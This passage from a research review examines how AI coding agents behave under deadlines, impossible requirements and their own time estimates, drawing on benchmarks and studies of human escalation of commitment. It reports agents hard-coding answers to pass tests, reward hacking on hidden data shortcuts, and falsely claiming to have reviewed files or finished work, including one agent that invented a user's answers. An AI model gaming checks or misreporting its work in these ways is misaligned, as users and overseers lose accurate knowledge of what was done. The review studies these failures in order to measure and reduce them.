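The drop reappeared on the parser with both models. It disappeared on the URL shortener, which had shown the largest gap in the first experiment, and rate limiters written under urgent wording scored higher than those written under calm wording. Across all three tasks, Sonnet scored 0.15 points out of 10 lower under urgent wording. The post suggests that agents under urgent wording left unnecessary complexity out of the rate limiter. This is possible, but the reviewers never described any program as rushed or overbuilt, and they found the same kinds of bugs under every wording.

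In the follow-up, agents with an urgent deadline estimated 8 to 15 minutes, and agents told they could take days estimated 25 to 45 minutes. Both groups then worked for about 100 to 200 seconds, so the wording affected the estimates much more than the working time. Because every agent in both experiments gave an estimate, neither experiment can show how giving one affects the work.

### Failing against an impossible requirement

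Some coding tests use a time limit that no honest solution can meet. In one by Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than a general solution could. Its first attempt was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a function that relied on it, which passed the tests but failed on other lists. The model's activity pattern labeled "desperate" rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed.

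Amplifying the desperation pattern increased cheating on such tasks, while amplifying the "calm" pattern reduced it. In some runs with amplified desperation, the reasoning looked composed and methodical, so a user reading it would have seen no sign of pressure. *Under Pressure* (2026) tests small models on similar tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list without looking through it. The honest response is to say that the task is impossible, and the shortcut is to hard-code the answers to the visible tests.

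These limits apply to the program's speed, not the agent's working time, so an agent could spend all day on the function without being late. The tests resemble a missed estimate in that the agent repeatedly fails to meet a numerical target, and a more recent experiment suggests that repeated failure matters more than threats.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave five models 20 small Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. For example, one function had to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, yet a task was accepted only if every test passed. They worked under one of three conditions: no pressure, repeated failure, or a threat of shutdown.

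Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. In the planned test of the two kinds of pressure together, cheating rose somewhat under pressure, but the increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses.

The three models that cheated did so in 68 percent of runs without pressure, 86 percent with repeated failure and 67 percent under the shutdown threat. This comparison by type of pressure was made after the results were known, so it needs a fresh test. If the pattern holds up, it is a reason to worry about missed estimates, since an agent usually runs late because its attempts keep failing. But the repeated-failure condition also included criticism, which a missed estimate doesn't involve unless the user complains.

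Ozer and Nti tested time pressure only in written dilemmas, where a model chose between an honest option and a shortcut but did no actual work. Answering as themselves, seven models chose the shortcut once in 700 dilemmas, across five conditions that included time pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in the dilemmas but cheated in most of its coding runs. Asking an agent what it would do if it were running late is therefore not a useful test of whether it would cut corners.

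A short instruction had a much larger effect than any of the pressure. It told the agent to put the specification first, leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict in its report, and said this was an acceptable outcome. With this instruction, the five original models and two more didn't cheat in any of 280 runs, half of them under repeated failure. The instruction both settled the conflict and allowed the agent to fail a test, so it's unclear which mattered. Either way, the agents seem to have cheated largely because of how they interpreted the task. An agent that misses its estimate faces a similar ambiguity if nobody has said whether meeting the 60-minute estimate or completing the migration takes priority.

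### Cheating without an urgent deadline

Agents often cheat even without time pressure. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a shortcut hidden in the data. In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as a device, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could score well on the public test by looking up a source's earlier results instead of learning to predict them, but this approach failed on a hidden test with new sources.

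Two judge models classed an average of 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The agents had a time budget and could check how much was left, but their instructions contained no urgency or threat. If the same tasks with an urgent deadline also led to cheating in 57 percent of runs, the deadline would explain none of it.

In half of the runs, the prompt included a warning against leaked information, overlapping sources and similar shortcuts. The rate was 60.2 percent without the warning and 54.0 percent with it. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose, but the increase could be due to chance.

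The figure with the warning is more informative. Without the warning, the agents were told to get the best public score and not to use the test answers. Looking up a source in the training data broke neither rule, and many data scientists would try it. The warning explicitly prohibited such solutions, but agents still submitted them in more than half of the runs.

The warning also had far less effect than the instruction used by Ozer and Nti. The models and tasks differed, but so did the advice. The coding agents were told exactly which test to leave failing, while the machine-learning agents had to judge for themselves whether a gain was legitimate and were still instructed to keep improving the score.

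Before settling on these tasks, Prasad and colleagues tried to provoke cheating in agents that ran experiments on training a language model. They told the agents that the results were for a funding demo and had to be strong, cut the computing budget for each experiment, and set targets that the agents couldn't reach. None of these few runs produced clear cheating, which shows that pressure and a tight budget don't always lead to shortcuts. The researchers suggest that an agent doing open-ended work always has another legitimate adjustment to try. A migration with one hard-to-fix bug may offer fewer.

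### Whether a shortcut saves anything

In subaud's second run, the worse programs took longer to write, but on longer jobs cheating can use far fewer tokens than honest work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, attempted exploits used 5 to 45 percent as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. None of them earned any reward, but an agent that expected its exploit to work could reasonably see it as a way to stay within a budget. Agents tend to underestimate their token use, so these savings matter most if they treat a token estimate as a target.

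A tighter limit can also reduce cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, stopped agents after ten minutes. With more time, some agents might have realized they couldn't solve the problem and started to cheat, while others might have replaced an early hard-coded answer with a real solution. Results from a single time limit can't show which effect is larger, and that could change with the difficulty of the task.

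### From an imposed deadline to the agent's own number

The experiments differ from a missed self-issued estimate in several ways at once.

| Situation | Source of the pressure | Urgency or stated consequences | Could honest work succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Messages from systems, managers and executives | Both, increasing to near-total loss | No |
| Jiang and Tang | A conflict between the user's goal and a rule | Urgency | Not in some tasks |
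| subaud | The user's deadline | Urgency and a customer demo | Yes, within minutes |
| Ozer and Nti | A contradictory test, plus failure or a threat | Criticism or shutdown | It couldn't pass every test |
| Missed self-issued estimate | The agent's own forecast | None | Yes, but late |

A bare estimate has no authority, stated consequences or urgency behind it. These give an agent reasons to treat a number as binding and to expect a bad reaction if it admits to missing it, so both of those links in the chain described earlier are weaker without them. The Tokyo agent refused to break the rule once the urgent wording was gone. In subaud's follow-up, adding an urgent deadline to an otherwise relaxed request lowered the parser's score from 7.31 to 6.81, though with only four programs of each kind.

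An agent that misses its own estimate can also easily be honest about it, for example by saying that a migration needs another half hour. In PropensityBench, by contrast, an agent that gave up received a more forceful message, and the safe tool never worked, however long the agent persisted. The violation rates under imposed pressure are therefore probably higher than the rates a missed estimate would cause, but they aren't enough to determine how much higher.

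Two points do carry over to estimates that agents issue themselves. An agent can discover from its own work that it will run over time or budget, and repeated failure may make cheating more likely even without a threat. Both would apply to the migration at minute 50.

A user who replies "fine, 60 minutes, the customer is seeing it at four" supplies the missing authority, consequence and urgency. If the user mentions the customer before asking for the estimate, the agent may give a lower one, as happened in subaud's follow-up, and have less time to fix anything that goes wrong.

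## What agents report when work is unfinished

Users usually learn what an agent did from its final message, so if that message is wrong, an abandoned job can look finished. Agents often skip part of the work without saying so, even when they have no deadline and have given no estimate.

Researchers detect false reports by comparing the agent's final message with a log in which the harness, not the agent, records each tool call and its result. If an agent reports that all tests pass, researchers look in the log for the command that ran them and its output. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, an agent made this claim after only reading files and searching the text of the tests.

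Comparing an agent's report with its log doesn't require judging intent, because a false report misleads the user whether the agent meant to deceive or believed it had finished. Some claims are harder to check than others. For example, a log can prove that an agent never opened a file, but it may not contain enough information to prove that a web service now works.

### Reviews of unread files

Smyth and colleagues designed their benchmark, OverclaimBench, to test claims that can be checked against a log. Agents running on twelve models reviewed five collections of 100 to 519 files and wrote a one-page brief on each. The tasks were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release some software, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next round of work. The prompts were neutral and asked each agent to describe the scope of its review. Every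 collection fit in the context window of every proprietary model, so agents running on those models had room to read every file.

A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. This test is lenient, since one line of a long file is enough to pass. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each report on an incomplete review, along with a list of the unopened files, and decided whether the agent had admitted the review was incomplete, not mentioned it, or falsely claimed a full review.

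Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, and 80.4 percent of the reports on these incomplete reviews were misleading. The last three columns below cover only the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
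| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Four open-weight models | 39% | 25% | 14% | 61% |

Gemini refused the three code reviews, so its row covers 40 runs instead of 100.

In the most extreme run that Smyth and colleagues describe, Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. Opus 5 reported its unfinished work honestly, telling the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and naming the largest group it had skipped.

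A reviewer may not need to read every file to decide whether software is ready for release, so the 67.9 percent figure doesn't measure bad work. People may also disagree about when an agent should mention a gap, although the prompts had asked for the scope of the review. That disagreement doesn't affect the explicit false claims, which agents made in 52.8 percent of the incomplete runs. When the researchers had Opus 4.8 judge each report eight times, it gave the same verdict every time on 91 percent of them, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

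The researchers had also planted serious defects in the files, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of these defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. Unread files explain most of the difference. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8 percent of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted they hadn't reviewed everything missed even more defects, 76.8 percent, partly because many of these admissions came from the difficult proof review, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

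These rates are probably higher than a user would see on an average job. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones, and they developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus.

### Splitting the work among subagents

An agent can often hand parts of a job to subagents, which are other copies of a model that do the work and return a summary. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them from using subagents in another 600.

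| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects found | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

With subagents, the chance of receiving a misleading report fell by a third across all the runs. The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, which is true of the incomplete reviews. But a user doesn't know in advance which reviews will be incomplete, so the rate across all the runs is more relevant to them.

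The incomplete reviews in the two conditions aren't directly comparable either. When subagents had opened nearly everything, the remaining gaps were probably smaller and easier for the main agent to overlook. The main agent may also have known only what its subagents told it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

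### Reports in ordinary use

Misleading reports are also common outside benchmarks, but serious ones are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by Transluce, which makes tools for analyzing agents. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers agreed to share, and the rest were Transluce's own.

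A judge model checked sessions for "overselling", which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. It found some overselling in 34.7 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 percent. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 5.7 and 0.1 percent. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code reaching production. A second model argued against each severe verdict before it was accepted.

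Transluce describes a severe case in which an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned only blank answers. The agent invented the answers and saved them as the user's decisions. Transluce also describes a mild, borderline case in which an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" even though the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen the link.

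*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, from November 2026, also uses SWE-chat. It examines 339 claims that a user challenged and the agent then conceded were wrong or unsupported, to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
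| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of an audio fault as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new version healthy because the old one had passed a check |

These agents had often done real work, and the one that used the wrong repository had first passed 225 tests. After a user challenged a false claim, the agent spent a median of 5.6 minutes on the problem and the user wrote a median of three messages. A shortcut that lets an agent meet its estimate can therefore make the whole job take longer.

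The researchers separately checked 435 reports sampled without regard to complaints and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.2 percent). They caution that this rate describes their sample and isn't an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, which gives reports unequal chances of selection, and they couldn't resolve every claim from the logs.

The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the log, guided by the four categories. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked Astra to find unfaithful claims, those figures fell to 60 and 79 percent. Telling the model what to look for probably helped, but the two setups also differed in other ways. The researchers warn that their own labels may share some of the detector's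 errors.

### Why the rates range from 2 to 80 percent

Most of the differences between the published rates come from their different definitions and denominators. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 moments in 20,574 real sessions when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate reporting by the agent featured in 22.6 percent of those objections.

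| Source | Rate | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Incomplete reviews | A false claim of a full review, or silence about the gap |
| Smyth and colleagues | 35.9% | All reviews | A false claim of a full review |
| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | 37.2% | Sampled reports | Any false or unsupported claim about the work |
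| Transluce | 34.7% | SWE-chat sessions | Any overselling |
| Transluce | 1.8% | SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling |
| Tang, Chen and colleagues | 22.6% | Developers' objections | Inaccurate reporting that a developer noticed |

The largest gap, between Transluce's 34.7 and 1.8 percent, is due to how severe a misstatement had to be to count, since both figures come from the same judge and the same sessions. The 34.7 percent is close to the 37.2 percent from the November study, which also counts small misstatements. Both studies used SWE-chat, so their agreement is little evidence about other developers. The similar 35.9 percent from OverclaimBench is a coincidence, because that benchmark counts only one kind of false claim on unusually demanding jobs.

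The rate at which agents hide unfinished work depends on the denominator. Agents can hide unfinished work only when they have left some, so the rate will be much higher among incomplete jobs than among all jobs. The share of developers' objections that concern inaccurate reporting is not a rate per session. Even if each of those objections came from a different session, they would appear in at most 18 percent of sessions. Developers also miss many false claims, or notice them without objecting. Tang, Chen and colleagues found that objections became less frequent over time while the share about inaccurate reporting grew, which may mean that agents are improving at the work faster than at reporting on it.

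How often agents overstate their work also varies with the task and the user. The same Transluce judge found overselling about six times as often in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failed runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 48 percent of failed retail tasks, but in only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may make fewer false claims to a customer who can check, or the customer may catch a false claim and keep the conversation going until the agent corrects it. The telecom tasks also differ in other ways, so checking may not explain the whole gap.

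### What reports leave out

An agent's final report can be accurate and still omit most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed all 5,851 sessions in their copy of SWE-chat and found that the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But a model given only the report could reconstruct only about a fifth of the kinds of actions in the session. Reports on sessions that later needed human correction were nearly as complete as the rest, so a user can't identify a bad session by how much its report leaves out.

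Their measure of how many claims were false failed validation because the model that checked the claims against the log was much more lenient than a human coder. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model found no support for 35.3 percent of the claims, and the true share is probably higher. This figure resembles the rates in the table above, but it shouldn't be treated as another estimate of about a third.

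In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the missing details would matter to a supervisor. They had agents work on 37 real software issues in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a model wrote questions about facts in the log, such as which attempts had failed. In fresh sessions, the same model answered the questions using either the agent's reports or the full record.

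| Source of the answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

The agents could nearly always supply the missing facts when asked, so they still had the information. They may not have withheld it deliberately, since any short report has to leave things out. In one run, an agent found that changing a password on a website with certain custom user models could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. The agent didn't explain in its progress reports when this would happen, so a supervisor relying on them wouldn't have known to ask.

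The gap remained for 30 issues where hidden tests confirmed the fix. A reader could answer 57 percent of the final questions from the reports and 92 percent from the full record. In the largest group of facts that a reader could not recover, the report mentioned the subject but gave too little detail to answer the question.

A model wrote the questions, which may have favored small details that no supervisor needs. Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions relevant to a supervisor's decisions, and the gap on those was still 36 points. They also had a model rewrite the reports using the full record, at roughly the same total length. This raised the share of correct answers by about eight points, but most of the gap remained.

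If the migration agent gets past a failing test at minute 50 by holding back an upgrade to one component, the log may therefore show this clearly while the report omits it, even if everything in the report is true.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich provide the closest evidence that an agent's earlier statement shapes its later report. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. For 2,327 sessions they then calculated a "repair index":

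repair index = (share of the report found in the plan) − (share of the report found in the log)

The matching actions have to appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read the configuration, edit the code and run the tests, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited the code and ran the tests. All of the reported actions are in the plan and half are in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An index above zero means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

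The median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But the index was higher when agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's fitted model, the index is 0.77 higher for an agent that followed none of its plan than for one that followed all of it. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed this figure.

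Part of this relationship follows from the arithmetic. If an agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. This means the index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, which would produce some upward trend even if the plan had no influence on the report.

The labels may add to the trend. The researchers classified plans and reports by their wording and log entries by the tool used, so a plan and a report could look alike just because both are prose. The plan and the report may also both echo the user's request. Scoring each plan and log against a report from a different session would be a useful control, because any trend that remained couldn't come from the plan's influence on the report.

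The finding may also apply to estimates, since an estimate is an earlier statement by the agent. Researchers could test this directly using existing logs in which an agent estimated how long a task would take and later reported how long it took. They could check whether the reported time is closer to the estimate or to the time shown by the timestamps.

### What developers have acknowledged

AI companies have described false claims of finished work in their own products. According to *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible software tasks, such as a request to modify code that didn't exist. OpenAI states in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding work. The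 news site Forkast describes a case from the same document in which the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic now scores false completion claims in its own tests.

OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet 93.6 percent of their reports on incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Training models to admit that a task is impossible may not teach them to admit that they left a possible but tedious task unfinished.

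The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested another cause to Nolan. Companies train models to solve problems without using too much computing power, and this aim can conflict with the user's instructions. If Bengio is right, agents have a reason to cut work short even when nobody has mentioned time or cost.

### What an estimate could add

The agents in OverclaimBench overclaimed even though they had no estimate to meet. The SWE-chat sessions are less clear evidence that agents overclaim without such pressure, since some of those developers presumably had deadlines or had asked for estimates. No one has tested whether agents make false reports more often when they have issued an estimate themselves.

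An estimate could lead to more misleading reports even if agents were no less honest about unfinished work. If agents stopped earlier to meet their estimates, the share of incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench might rise from 68 to 80 percent. If 80.4 percent of the reports on those reviews were still misleading, the share of all reviews with a misleading report would rise from 55 to 64 percent. This is a reason to score unfinished work and the honesty of the report separately, as in the experiment outlined earlier.

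An agent's own time estimate could also make it more or less candid about unfinished work. An agent that promised to finish in an hour might hide a gap to appear on time, or it might admit the gap more readily because the time limit explains why it stopped. An increase in misleading reports would be hard to detect in some models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which already gave them on 96 percent of its incomplete reviews. Opus 5, at 59 percent, would be more informative to test.

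*AgentDecept* (2026) is the benchmark closest to this question. It has 477 tasks with six sources of pressure, and it scores whether an agent's report misrepresents what the agent observed or did. But the testers fix each pressure before the run begins, so the pressure comes from them rather than from the agent's own estimates. The pressure was also imposed in subaud's customer-demo experiment, where an agent falsely reported that all requirements were complete.

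## What commitments and budgets do to people

No published study has isolated how AI agents respond to their own estimates, but researchers have studied people in comparable positions since the 1970s. Research on escalation of commitment predicts that people will put too much into a failing course of action because they chose it. Research on goals and budgets predicts the opposite failure, that people will cut quality or misreport results to appear on target.

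The prediction that fits an agent depends on what the agent is committed to. Suppose the agent on the library migration decided at the start to write a compatibility layer between the old and new libraries, and this layer is why a third of the tests still fail at minute 50. An agent committed to the layer would keep repairing it until minute 90 instead of trying something else, so escalation would make it miss its estimate. An agent committed to its 60-minute estimate would hand over whatever it had at minute 60, so that commitment could make it cut corners.

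### Staw's investment experiment

Barry Staw, who studied behavior in organizations, introduced the idea of escalation in 1976 with an experiment on business students. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) describe its design in *Escalation Bias*. The students played executives at a company with falling earnings. Some studied ten years of sales and profit figures and put $10 million of research money into one of the company's two divisions. Half of them then read that their division had recovered over the next five years while the other declined, and half read the reverse. They then divided another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion. Other students made only this second decision, after somebody else had made the first.

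Students who had picked the division themselves gave it 64.8 percent of the new money (about $13 million) if it was failing and 46.0 percent (about $9.2 million) if it was doing well. Whether the division was failing made less difference to students who had inherited the choice, and they gave a failing division far less than the students who had picked it did.

Staw's explanation was self-justification. Investing more lets people put off admitting a mistake, to themselves or to others, because the original decision will look right if the division recovers. His procedure probably strengthened this motive, because the students who made the first choice also had to write a short justification of it.

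One of several rival explanations comes from prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when all their options look like losses. A bad result could therefore lead them to gamble on a recovery even if they had no wish to save face. Wallis and Wallis, in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, repeat another objection, that the experiment doesn't separate the effects of responsibility and preference. Students who picked a division presumably thought it was the better one, and some still thought so after five bad years. Many of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other division from the start.

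Armstrong and colleagues also question whether the extra spending was a mistake. The case didn't give enough information to tell which division would earn more, so a student could reasonably defend investing in either. They add that escalation can be rational for a manager whose career depends on having no recorded failures, even if it costs the company money.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Sleesman and colleagues called escalation one of the most robust and costly decision errors in organizational research. But direct attempts to repeat Staw's result have been much less consistent. Publication bias could explain some of the difference, since a meta-analysis draws largely on published studies and journals have tended to favor positive results.

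In the 1980s, Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect. Their 96 participants gave the failing division 46 percent of the money, compared with 64.8 percent in Staw's study. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's case materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons, participants gave their first choice an average of 54.1 percent after bad results and 55.2 percent after good ones. In five of the seven, participants gave less after bad results than after good ones, the opposite of escalation.

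*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) ran all four of Staw's conditions in Polish with 365 participants, 50 percent more than he had. Participants gave more money to successful divisions than to failing ones, and having made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. But the researchers left out the written justification, so their participants may have felt less responsible than Staw's.

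Other results are mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it.

Results also depend on the method. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same participants honored past spending in written scenarios but did the reverse when they made real choices. Ozer and Nti's models also behaved differently in written dilemmas and in coding work. Escalation may well occur under some conditions, but it isn't consistent enough in people to assume that agents do it too.

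### Staw's case given to a model

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 6,500 trials, starting with 500 runs of each of Staw's four conditions. The table shows how much of the new money went to the original division when the decision-maker had made the first choice.

| Decision-maker | After bad results | After good results |
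|---|---|---|
| Staw's students | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues' students | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| o4-mini | 23.3% | 72.1% |

The model followed the results much more closely than people did. It also gave less to a failing division it had chosen ($4.65 million of the $20 million) than to one it had inherited ($5.18 million), which is the reverse of Staw's responsibility effect.

Responsibility may not explain that difference of about half a million dollars. When the model had made the first choice, and only then, Barkett and colleagues told it that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. This warning could have made it more careful with the failing division. Staw's experiment is also famous, so o4-mini may have been trained on descriptions of it and recognized the setup.

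The model was just as unlikely to support escalation when it advised somebody else. In 500 trials, an executive proposed putting more money into a failing division, and the model never supported the plan.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. An executive advised by an assistant escalated in 46.2 percent of trials, while two peers deciding together escalated in 99.2 percent. The peer result is a warning for systems in which agents review one another's plans, but Barkett and colleagues don't say how much money counted as escalation, and some of their figures conflict. They list the average share given to the consumer division as 0.462 with an adviser and 0.992 between peers. These numbers repeat the escalation rates and can't produce the overall average of 0.487 in the same table.

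In the last experiment, the model played an executive with a personal stake in a declining division. The executive had championed the division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget. The experiment had no version with a neutral role, so it can't show how much the attachment added. The stock options also gave the executive a financial reason to support the division.

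The reported allocations may partly reflect how the researchers extracted the model's answers. The averages and quartiles are almost exactly what would result if the model had given 64.61 percent in about 72 percent of the trials and 83.60 percent in about 26 percent. A model would be unlikely to choose 64.61 percent of $50 million, or $32.305 million, over a thousand times.

For self-issued estimates, the most relevant result comes from o4-mini acting alone, because the model had really made the first choice. It showed no sign of defending that choice. But it had chosen a division rather than forecast a number, and o4-mini is now an old model.

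### Search agents with a dead end behind them

More recently, Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether agents with tools stay on a failing path when they could change direction. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and events. In one task, the agent had to find which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. Following a delegation to the event led to the answer, while following the organizing committee led to an unrelated company.

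Before the agent started, the researchers filled its history with ten search steps along the wrong route. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. As a control, they used an equally long history of searches about irrelevant documents, to separate the effect of failed work from that of a longer context. They counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the useful route.

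Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, with Claude Opus 5 at 15. Qwen3-Next's rate fell much further, from 87 percent after the irrelevant searches to 23.5 percent after the dead end. With no history, it switched every time.

This escalation-like pattern probably doesn't come from self-justification. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described the same failed work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant, and found no difference in switching for any model. The largest gap was for Qwen3-Next, which switched less after somebody else's work, the opposite of what self-justification would produce. A simpler explanation is that failed searches fill the context with names and leads that the agent keeps following. The prompt also told the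 agent to continue "from where you left off", which encourages it more strongly to carry on when it has leads to follow.

The researchers also let agents follow the dead end themselves by rigging the early search results. Many of these runs ended before the agent reached an unrigged result, but agents that did reach one generally switched paths. The invented histories may therefore overstate how firmly agents stick to paths they have actually taken.

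Another part of the study compared the effects of users' hypotheses with those of agents' own. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Agents' own hypotheses had smaller and less consistent effects. The comparison isn't exact, because the user's hypothesis was wrong by design while an agent's own could be right or wrong. Still, there is reason to suspect that a number from the user would influence some agents more than their own number.

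### Unmet goals and overstated results

Research on goals explains more directly why someone would cut corners to meet an estimate. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of studies have found that specific, challenging goals improve performance, but they argue that managers set too many such goals and overlook the side effects.

One of those side effects is dishonesty. *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants were given a target for a word puzzle and others were asked to do their best. Participants who missed their target were more likely to overstate how much they had done. This happened whether or not they earned money for reaching the target, and it was especially common among those who fell just short.

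If agents behave similarly, the risk of a false report is greatest near minute 60 of the migration, when one or two tests still fail and "all tests pass" is almost true, rather than at minute 50, when a third of the tests are failing. An experiment that compared only on-time and late runs could miss this, because it would group near misses with runs that were far from finished.

Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, lists workplace examples of the same problem. To meet sales targets, salespeople report sales that never happened, manufacturers ship unfinished products, and service centers carry out unnecessary repairs. As the repairs show, a target can also lead to extra work if it counts that work. Time and token estimates reward finishing early or using fewer tokens, so they would push an agent toward doing too little.

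### Auditors and their time budgets

Auditors work under time budgets that look much more like an agent's estimate. An accounting firm typically budgets hours for each part of an audit, and managers use the budget to judge staff. An auditor who is running late has several choices much like those in the migration.

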